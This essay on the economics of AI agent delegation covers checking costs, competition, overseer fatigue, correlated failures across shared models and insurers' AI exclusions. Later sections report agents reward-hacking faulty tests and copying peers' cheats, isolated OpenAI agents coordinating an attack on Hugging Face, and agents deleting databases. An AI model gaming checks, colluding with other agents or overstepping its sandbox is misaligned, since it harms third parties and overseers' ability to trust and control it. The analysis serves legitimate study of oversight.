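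## When is delegation sensible for each user but harmful for everyone together?

The car rental firms that relied on PocketOS spent a Saturday without their bookings because of an agent they had not chosen. The delegation rule compares b, the saving per task, with pL, the failure rate times the loss from a severe failure. It gives the right answer for everyone only if L includes losses like those of the rental firms. A user who knows p exactly may still leave those losses out because other people bear them.

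Suppose an agent saves its user $20 a task and fails severely once in 10,000 tasks. Each failure costs the user $50,000 and other people $450,000. The two expected losses per task are

user: $50,000 / 10,000 = $5

everyone together: $500,000 / 10,000 = $50

The user delegates and comes out $15 ahead, while everyone together, including the user, ends up $30 worse off.

Delegation breaks even for the user at a failure rate of 20/50,000, or 1 in 2,500, and for everyone together at 20/500,000, or 1 in 25,000. Users who know that an agent fails more often than 1 time in 2,500 will avoid it, and if it fails less often than 1 time in 25,000, delegation benefits people overall. Private and collective interests conflict only between those two rates. An agent that keeps improving will pass through that range, and its users will start delegating while it still fails up to ten times as often as the collective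 break-even rate.

### A check that doesn't pay

The user could also delegate and check the result. Suppose a check takes $6 of the user's time and catches 80% of severe failures. It cuts the user's expected loss from $5 to $1, which isn't worth $6 to the user, but it also cuts other people's expected loss from $45 to $9. A checked task is worth 20 − 6 − 1 − 9 = $4 to everyone together, so delegation has a net benefit if the user checks. But the user gains $2 by skipping the check, which raises other people's expected loss by $36.

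An 80% catch rate is optimistic for a person reading prompts. Anthropic's testers managed 13.6%. At that rate, checking would barely be worth $6 even when counting the benefit to everyone, and delegation would still lose about $29 a task.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses an economic model to show a similar gap among investors. Firms have a private reason to control their agents, because an agent that diverts computing capacity from useful work reduces its owner's income. But if the diversion also harms other firms, private investors may not count all the costs. Each investor allows for their own exposure to a loss but takes its probability as given. The paper's real-world example is the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The model can show how the gap arises, but its size in practice depends on who bears the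 losses.

### Who pays to find a shared flaw?

Checking can also benefit people who have no dealings with the user. Suppose 1,000 companies run the same agent, and a $2,000 audit would reveal a flaw that will cost each of them $100 on average. The audit is worth $100,000 to them together, but no company will spend $2,000 to save itself $100. Economists would call the audit's findings a public good, because one company can use them without leaving less for the others, and it is hard to keep them from companies that didn't pay.

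*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes this argument about the tests that researchers use to compare AI models. Whoever builds a good test pays for the experts and the validation, while regulators, buyers and the public share the benefits. The paper also argues that the problem gets worse as models improve, because builders have to keep replacing tests that have become too easy for the best models.

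AI developers may have the same problem with their reputations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could turn the public against the whole industry. A developer that prevents such a disaster protects its rivals too, so each has some reason to leave the expense of prevention to others. According to the paper, a rule requiring all developers to take precautions could raise their profits as well as everyone's welfare.

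A company that serves all the users has a better reason to pay for the audit. If the agent's provider kept 2% of the $100,000 benefit, perhaps because satisfied customers renewed their subscriptions, the audit would pay for itself. One user's complaint can also help the rest. After PocketOS lost its database, Railway gave all its customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its API. But this works only when somebody reports the flaw, and a user who quietly restores a backup may never report it.

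### Competing with firms that check less

Competition can also lead users to check too little. Suppose two software firms share $100 of profit a day. If only one checks its agents' work, the other delivers faster and takes $70. A firm that skips the checks also loses an average of $15 a day to severe failures. The table shows what one firm earns.

| | Rival checks | Rival skips checks |
|---|---|---|
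| Firm checks | $50 | $30 |
| Firm skips checks | $55 | $35 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns $5 more by skipping the checks. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip them and earn $35, although they would have earned $50 if both had checked. This prisoner's dilemma hurts the firms even if their failures harm nobody else.

If failures cost a careless firm more than $20 a day, both firms would check. Customers get their work sooner when neither firm checks. If that is worth more than $30 a day to them and the failures don't harm outsiders, the race does more good than harm.

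In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict that companies which insist on strict human oversight will probably fall well behind those that give AI more control, and may become uncompetitive. They don't measure how much business careful companies lose. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents a preliminary economic model in which people are penalized for producing less than average. In the model, anyone who hands more work to AI raises that average, which pressures everyone else to do the same.

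Competition could also reward checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that the ability to verify AI's work will become one of the hardest advantages for rivals to copy, but also that the market will push firms towards deploying agents unverified. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether customers can tell which firms verify their agents' work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a company dealing with another firm's agent can't see how well that firm controls it. It compares this to the used-car market, where sellers of good cars struggle to get a fair price because buyers can't recognise quality.

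### More output than anyone can read

In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. This gives some idea of how much checking people can do.

Departments vary widely around the average. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists how long one person would need to read a week of their agents' output: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, so someone who spent a full 40-hour week reading would get through less than a tenth of it.

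These figures measure the volume of text, and people don't need to read all of it. Much of what a coding agent writes while it works may be useless once the code is finished. The figures also don't show how much employees read or what they missed. But 250 words a minute is a speed for reading ordinary prose, and checking code or a contract for mistakes would take longer.

There are signs that the staff were still supervising the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the time in their sessions waiting for a person. Some may have been waiting for a new task, but they were evidently not running unattended all day. The share of sessions employees spent on "meta-work", or managing agents, rose from 10% to 22%. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that meta-work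 includes writing instructions for agents as well as reviews and monitoring, so only part of the increase is oversight.

The study also checked whether code quality had declined. It compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. According to Park, engineers deleted or reverted the two kinds equally often. This supports the view that people can safely read less, at least for ordinary errors. But deletions and reversions mostly reflect average reliability, so they would reveal little about the risk of rare disasters.

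Anthropic sells the agents it studied and hasn't released the raw data. It is also an unusual workplace, where one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. That comment is consistent with the argument about competition, but it doesn't show that rivals cause the pressure.

### Where will the next checkers come from?

People learn to check work partly by doing it. A company pays to train a junior engineer, who may later use those skills somewhere else. If AI can do the junior's tasks more cheaply, each company can save money by hiring fewer juniors and recruiting experienced people from its competitors. But if they all do this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to recruit.

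Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their own knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues think the decline could start before AI can do a job, because people have less reason to spend years learning work they expect AI to take over.

At Anthropic, the share of juniors among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Park reports no large change in non-technical departments, where juniors still made up 26% of new hires. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The decline may not be limited to Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. Hochstein worries that an industry without junior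 engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. That shortage is still a forecast, because juniors whom companies turned away in 2026 would not have become senior for years.

The loss might matter less if checking required less expertise. Anthropic analyzed seven months of Claude Code sessions and found that people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often, but experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. However, finding a hidden fault is a different skill from completing a task. In the experiment with silent defects, advanced programmers did far better than beginners, although both groups were very small.

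Meng models the long-run danger as a debt that grows whenever people use AI for work they couldn't reproduce or verify themselves. During quiet periods people come to expect fewer failures, so they rely on AI more and practise less, which makes a crisis more likely. In the introduction, Meng calls this a necessary consequence of rational Bayesian updating, but the model uses a simpler rule: each period without a crisis lowers the perceived risk by a fixed proportion. Meng acknowledges that a true Bayesian who understood how the danger builds up wouldn't necessarily relax. Meng also assumes that the debt compounds faster than skills fade, and notes that otherwise the problem could correct itself. The model shows that a quiet period could be dangerous, but both assumptions need testing on people who work with AI.

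### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Applying Bainbridge's point about industrial operators to AI agents, they argue that as an agent does more, its user gives the work less attention, gets less practice at it, and finds errors harder to catch. The user also has to judge plans and actions that arrive faster than anyone can follow, while doing their own work.

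A careless approval could also slightly harm other users, because developers often train and evaluate their systems using signals from users, such as whether they approve of an output. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and leave out awkward details. That would make the next version harder for everyone to oversee.

The paper reviews earlier research and presents no new data, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others. The experiments on automation complacency and rare targets are good evidence that attention declines within a session. The evidence on lasting skill loss is less direct. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from supervising an agent. They call the training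 loop "potential" and don't show that it has made any particular agent harder to oversee.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their first point is strong for an agent with access to a live database, but weaker for one that drafts a document and waits for review. The experiment on silent defects offers some support for each side. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, but people did better after the researchers showed them their own mistakes.

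Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but they think explanations and logs are of little use to someone too tired to read them. They want employers to reward careful checking and to assign it to someone who doesn't benefit when the work goes through. In the earlier example, the user keeps the $20 and also decides whether to spend $6 on a check. An employee whose only job was to prevent failures would have no reason to skip the check.

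### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues take the argument much further, claiming that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff, who can refuse orders. If AI does this work instead, people lose the influence it gives them, even if they can still vote and choose what to buy. Companies could then use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of their future this way, which could lead to human extinction.

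Society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked. The harm comes from the total amount of delegation, as when each car adds almost nothing to a traffic jam. The formula b − pL can't capture this risk because the damage from any one task is almost zero.

The paper contains some data, mostly about the present. For example, labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. The economy therefore depends heavily on people today, but the paper relies mainly on argument for its claims that this dependence keeps the economy serving them and that people won't coordinate in time. Historical comparisons give some support. For example, oil-rich states rely less on taxes and respond less to their citizens.

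*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. They also require institutions to keep handing over control even as the effects become visible, which isn't certain, since people have restricted profitable technologies before. Anthropic's staff are a very small example of people noticing a problem early. Their agents were producing more than they could read, so they began building tools to monitor the agents. But those tools served the company's own interests, and a society would have to act on harms that no single company bears.

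### When the two interests agree

Other people can also benefit from delegation. A charity may answer more requests for help, or a software company may fix a fault that has been annoying its customers. In a survey of its own staff from August 2025, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. If each task brings other people a benefit e, unchecked delegation is worthwhile for everyone together when

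b + e > p × (user's loss + others' loss)

In the original example, e would have to be more than $30. If e were larger than other people's expected loss of $45, users who considered only themselves would delegate too little. The table shows several ways to align the two interests.

| Change to the example | User's expected gain per task | Everyone's expected gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 | −$30 |
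| The agent fails once in 50,000 tasks | $19 | $10 |
| A backup cuts all losses by 90% | $19.50 | $15 |
| Others gain $40 from each task | $15 | $10 |
| The user pays for others' losses in full | −$30 | −$30 |

In the last row, unchecked delegation is a bad idea for the user as well as for everyone else. The user would pay for the $6 check, since a checked task would earn $4. Contracts or liability rules could make the user bear far less of the cost and still get them to check. The check pays for itself once the user has to cover more than $25,000 of other people's $450,000 loss, or about 6%. Unchecked delegation would stop being profitable only if the user had to cover a third of that loss. But the threat of having to pay has less effect if the user would go bankrupt first, or if the victims can't tell whose agent harmed them.

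Providers and specialists could also take over much of the checking. A provider can spread the cost of a better check over all its users, and Anthropic's automated check did far better than its human testers. If such a check takes the user almost no money or effort, the user no longer has a reason to skip it. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. Outside checkers may also know too little about the user's systems. A reviewer who didn't know that two of PocketOS's volumes shared a name might also have approved the deletion.

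## How do shared models make many users fail at once?

Suppose a million people use AI agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe loss in any year. If their failures are independent, about 100 people suffer a severe loss each year, give or take 10. If all the failures instead have a single cause, such as a flaw in a model that everyone uses, the average is still 100 a year, but nobody suffers a severe loss in 9,999 years out of 10,000, and all million people do in the remaining year.

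Users can't tell from their own records whether failures are independent or share a cause, because each user has a 99.99% chance of a clean year either way. Pooling records would have exposed the losing agent with 780 happy users, but it helps much less when failures share a cause. If failures are independent, the pooled records will show about 100 losses in the first year. If they share a cause, the records will almost certainly show no losses, even after a decade and ten million years of use. But those ten million years amount to only ten independent trials, so the 95% upper bound on the annual risk is still about 26%.

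### Why the bad year costs more

A user who cares only about their own losses has no reason to mind whether other users' losses come all at once or are spread out. For society as a whole, a million losses in one year can be far worse than the same number spread over ten thousand years, because people recover from disasters with help from those who escaped them. Suppose the engineers who restore databases can handle 1,000 a week. They would clear 100 cases within a day, but a million would take them 19 years. Customers of a car rental firm that has lost its bookings can try another firm, unless that firm used the same agent and lost its bookings too.

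Insurance also fails when all users' failures share a single cause. If each loss costs $100,000, independent failures cost about $10 million a year in total. An insurer that charges each user $13 a year can pay for 130 losses, which is three standard deviations above the average. If the failures share a single cause, the average yearly cost per user is still $10, but losses in the year when everyone fails total $100 billion, or about 7,700 years of premiums.

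A shared cause also means one repair can protect everyone, as Railway's did after the PocketOS deletion. If a flaw hits users one after another, the early victims can warn the rest. The million-loss year therefore requires a flaw that hits nearly everyone before anyone can react.

### Counting independent systems

Real systems fall somewhere between full independence and a single cause. A standard formula converts a group of partly correlated systems into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose N systems each make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average answer has variance

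[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

because the sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. If M systems were independent, the variance would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of systems:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This equals N when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so adding more systems eventually adds almost nothing. The table applies this formula to the million users.

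| Correlation between users' failures | Average losses a year | Standard deviation | Effective number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01 between any two users' failures would be hard to notice, but across a million users it makes the standard deviation of the yearly total about 100 times what it would be if failures were independent.

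*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to groups of AI forecasters. In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price combines their opinions. The researchers gave ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, $100 each to bet on 50 questions, each with two possible answers. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the formula treats the ten as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%). Increasing the number of copies from five to 40 made no clear difference.

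They also measured errors across four families of small models. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten forecasters count as about 2.2 independent ones. Mixing models therefore helps, but even an unlimited number would count as only 2.5.

Part of the correlation seems to come from preference optimisation, a training stage in which developers push a model towards the kind of answer people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, which models may all have picked up from the same human writing. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the correlations. Some questions are also harder than others, which would make errors correlate in any group, including a group of people.

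The formula describes averages, but a user who asks a second AI to check the first cares about the chance that both fail. If each fails with probability p, that chance is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 1 in 10,000 and failures are independent, both AIs fail together once in 100 million tasks. With a correlation of 0.40, they fail together once in 25,000. The second AI still catches 60% of the first's failures, but a user who assumed independence underestimates the remaining risk by a factor of 4,000. Failures overlapped in the same way, on a smaller scale, when Anthropic's testers and its automated check missed many of the same dangerous commands.

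### The monoculture argument

A single disease can destroy an entire field planted with one variety of crop. Computer security researchers have long compared networks in which every machine runs the same software to such a field. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, extended the comparison to decisions and started the current research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when no shock disrupts the shared algorithm.

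In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a ranking from a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates and only one is any good. Each firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm's figures are 54%, 28% and 18%. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate unless the algorithm ranks that person last, so they succeed 82% of the time. If both use their own rankings, the firm that chooses first succeeds 50% of the time. When it fails, it has removed a weak candidate, and the other firm's separate ranking has a 65% chance of favouring the good one over the remaining weak one. Together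 they succeed

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 82.5%

of the time, slightly more often than with the better algorithm. But neither firm has a reason to keep its own ranking. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 41.25% | 39.95% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 44% | 41% |

Both firms switch to the algorithm, and both end up slightly worse off. The two software firms that skipped their checks faced the same dilemma. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under fairly general conditions, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is some more accurate algorithm that both would choose to adopt even though it would leave them worse off.

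The loss in this example is only half a percentage point. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in one kind of hiring market. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves open whether this holds in other models. The result also depends on firms competing for the same candidate. Two programmers whose agents write different software don't compete like this, so the older worry about monoculture, that a single disease can spread through all of it, matters more for them.

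### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Switching to another company's model protects users only if it has different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with existing results from two public leaderboards. The first had 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The second covered 349 models and 12,000 questions, most with ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

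Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Two accurate models also shared more of their errors than two inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. If that trend continues, better models will fail less often, but their remaining failures will be more alike. Users could then be right to trust the newest models more but mistaken in using one to check another.

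The researchers also used models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. In a hiring simulation, each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas choosing applicants at random would have shut out only 0.3%. That comparison exaggerates the harm, since sensible employers would agree that some applicants don't fit a job.

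Random guessing is also too low a baseline for the multiple-choice tests, because some wrong options are so tempting that two people answering independently would often choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by calculating how often other models' wrong answers coincided on each question. They then asked what predicts which pairs of models will share more errors than this baseline.

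Tieman and Markou's predictor comes from file compression. A compression program shortens text by exploiting patterns, so if two models write in similar patterns, their answers compress better together than separately. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's answers compressed together. They subtracted the part of this measure explained by the answers' length and mix of characters. Then they gave the same models ten unrelated tests, asking each question five times.

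Pairs whose writing was less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The average correlation was −0.216 after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity in meaning. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation, and it weakened to about −0.11 or −0.13 when they used better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared errors.

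Tieman and Markou also chose groups of five models for diversity on this measure and had them vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally accurate groups chosen without regard to diversity. Tieman and Markou suspect that the gain was small because the models didn't differ much to begin with, even though they came from 20 providers.

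### From AI errors to human judgements

People who consult the same models could also come to share the models' errors, even if they make the final decisions themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

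Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth, as one would expect when more news comes in. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

This is very weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. The later forecasts date from early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's launch and before any of the three models existed. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters who were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. A better test would be to study an office where everyone asks the same assistant about the same contract.

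Before ChatGPT, people already overestimated the likelihood of the same kinds of events that the models did, such as technological breakthroughs. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The comparison covers only five categories of question. If it is right, consulting a model may confirm a mistake that a colleague with different habits would have challenged.

### Failures that spread between agents

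Correlated failures can come from agents copying one another when they work together, as well as from shared weaknesses. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. Agents could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could dishonestly write code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

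Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. In teams, each agent could see what its teammates had submitted in the previous round. When that record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. A user who had tested the same model only on its own would have been badly wrong about how it behaved in a team.

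Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, a second AI reviewed each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Nearly every cheat in the record was labeled "rejected", but 34% of the agents that saw one still went on to cheat. They seem to have taken the record as permission to cheat as well as a working method. A warning from an honest agent helped more than the rejections did, and in one setup two warnings cut the number of cheats from 61 out of 80 to 2.

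Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule, so the cheating didn't always last.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed group might therefore limit the spread better than a group of identical agents, but Vaid's networks each used a single model, so they didn't test this. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of fault. Passing a bad test is far less serious than deleting a database. The experiments are strong evidence that agents copy one another's shortcuts, but much weaker evidence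 of how often this happens in ordinary work.

An incident in July 2026 shows that joint misbehaviour can also arise without anyone planting it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had begun exchanging messages. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the busiest period, over 90% of the agents active in the exchange joined quickly. The investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents recognised the attack as unethical but thought it would help their peers.

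This was far from ordinary use, since the test called for hacking and OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The 90% figure also leaves out the many agents that never found the messages. But a safety case that treated 1,200 agents as 1,200 chances for one to refuse and raise the alarm would have failed, because the agents ran on only a few models and mostly made the same choice once they were in contact.

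### From test answers to lost databases

None of these studies measured how often severe failures coincide. Most counted wrong answers, which are far more common than 1 in 10,000, and the correlation between common errors may be a poor guide to the correlation between rare ones. Models that share every popular misconception could still delete databases under quite different circumstances, and models that share few could delete them under the same circumstances.

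Real users also differ in ways that test questions don't. Each of the 2026 database losses required a weakness in the user's own setup, such as PocketOS's stray token. If a flaw affected all million users on the same day, but only one in 1,000 had such a weakness, there would be 1,000 severe losses rather than a million. That is still ten times the number in a normal year, but engineers could deal with them in a week.

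Users can share setups as well as models. Many customers use the same hosting company with the same default settings, and an automated check that everyone relies on could miss the same command everywhere. This weakens the argument that tests exaggerate the danger because they measure the models and leave out the variety of setups in which people use them.

Timing could also make real failures more correlated than test errors. A developer can send an update to every user at once, and an attacker who finds a message that fools one copy of a model can send it to the others. In 2024, one faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites that outage as the pattern a defect in a widely used AI model could follow.

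Theory also gives reason to expect models to fail in the same rare situations. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider several models that learn from the same data. If the data happen to contain no examples of a rare group, all the models can be accurate overall and still fail on every member of it. The calculation behind the rule of three gives the chance of such a gap when it is applied to the model's training examples instead of the user's experience. If a situation occurs once in 2,000 cases, 2,000 examples have a 37% chance of missing it, and about 6,000 are needed to reduce that chance to 5%. Suppose five models fail whenever their data omit the situation. The chance that all five fail on it is 37% if they learn from the same 2,000 examples, but only 0.7% if each has its own 2,000.

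Cohen and colleagues prove their result for a worst case in a simple classification problem. Commercial models learn from far more data, and their developers don't all use the same collection, though they draw on much of the same public internet. The argument is still a reason not to assume that rare failures are more independent than common ones. A situation too unusual for a user to have met may also be rare in the models' training data.

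### What worries insurers?

Insurers lose money when they misjudge whether losses will coincide, so their behaviour might reveal something that tests can't. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 for AI exclusions, which are clauses that remove certain AI-related losses from a policy. It also reports that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

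The risk of simultaneous losses is a prominent part of insurers' public explanation for seeking to exclude AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kalinich thinks the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million. Insurers can plan for one large claim, but pooling risks fails when a single cause produces a thousand claims, as with the $13 premiums above.

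The exclusions themselves mostly don't mention the risk of many claims at once. WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would apply to one customer's lawsuit as well as to ten thousand. AIG told regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase, but it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, published model exclusions that took effect in January 2026. One of the main forms, described in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, removes cover by type of harm, such as injury or property damage, so it would apply even if only one policyholder in the country had a claim.

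Chubb comes closest to singling out simultaneous losses. Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients. This exclusion is consistent with Chubb being comfortable with individual failures but afraid of correlated ones. Chubb also warns in a customer guide that AI may make losses "more correlated and systemic".

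Insurers have other reasons to exclude AI from coverage. CSIS cites a count in which American lawsuits involving generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025. Insurers also can't see which models their customers use or how carefully they use them, and they have few past claims to base prices on. Any of these reasons would justify an exclusion even if every AI failure were independent. The filings are therefore good evidence that insurers find AI hard to price, but only Chubb's wording is much evidence that insurers expect failures to coincide.

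Insurers that file for an exclusion also don't necessarily use it. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) found more insurers seeking permission to use Verisk's forms in July, but Carrier Management (2026) reported the same month that nobody would know how many had adopted them until policies came up for renewal. Some specialist insurers have started selling AI cover, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. These limits cap an insurer's loss on each customer, but 1,000 full claims on $25 million policies for the same flaw would still total $25 billion.

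## What do usage figures say about when agent risks become real?

Insurers have few past AI claims to go by, and claims arrive only after the damage is done, whereas usage figures come sooner. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) points out that only AI companies can see directly what people do with their tools. Anthropic has published usage figures since February 2025, at first on how people divide work with Claude in conversation and more recently also on what they let it do without asking for approval.

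### The automation share

For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and has a Claude model sort them into five types. The automation share is the share of conversations that fall into two of these types: directive use, and feedback loops, in which the user hands over a task and comes back with comments. The other three types count as augmentation: working on a task together, asking for explanations, and asking for an opinion on one's own work.

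| Sample from Claude.ai | Directive use | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

A few conversations in each sample fit none of the five types.

By August 2025 automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) suggested that better models might need fewer corrections, users might be growing more confident about handing over whole tasks, or the mix of users might have changed. Extending the trend from January would have put directive use at about 44% in November, but it fell to 32%.

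Part of the movement may come from the model that does the sorting. Appel and colleagues found an automation share of 49% in the August sample using Claude Sonnet 4, but 45% using the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic (2026) switched to Sonnet 4.5 for the November sample, and the share fell by four points, the same difference as between the two earlier models. Anthropic describes such effects as modest, and directive use rose between January and August whichever model did the sorting. So the rise looks real, but the size of the later fall is uncertain. Directive use also fell by more than automation as a whole, because feedback loops grew by about three points. Some people were evidently still handing over tasks but commenting more on the results.

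In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic also added features such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, which it thinks may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

The share of directive conversations can also fall because people who delegate a lot leave the sample. Suppose 30 of every 100 conversations come from programmers, who are directive 60% of the time, and 70 come from everyone else, who are directive 30% of the time. In total, 39 of the 100 are directive. If half of the programmers' conversations move to a coding agent, 30 of the remaining 85 are directive, or 35%, although nobody has become less willing to delegate. Something like this has been happening. Coding and similar work fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, and Anthropic (2026), reporting on February 2026, describes coding as moving to its API,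 which software, including Claude Code, uses to call the model. But the November shift towards augmentation appeared across many occupations, so departing programmers can explain only part of it.

The API figures have a similar problem. About three quarters of API use was automated in 2025, but the share dropped sharply in February 2026. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* attributes the drop to how workflows are classified. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. When an agent works alone for an hour, the data can therefore show hundreds of small tasks, none of which looks like an hour of delegated work.

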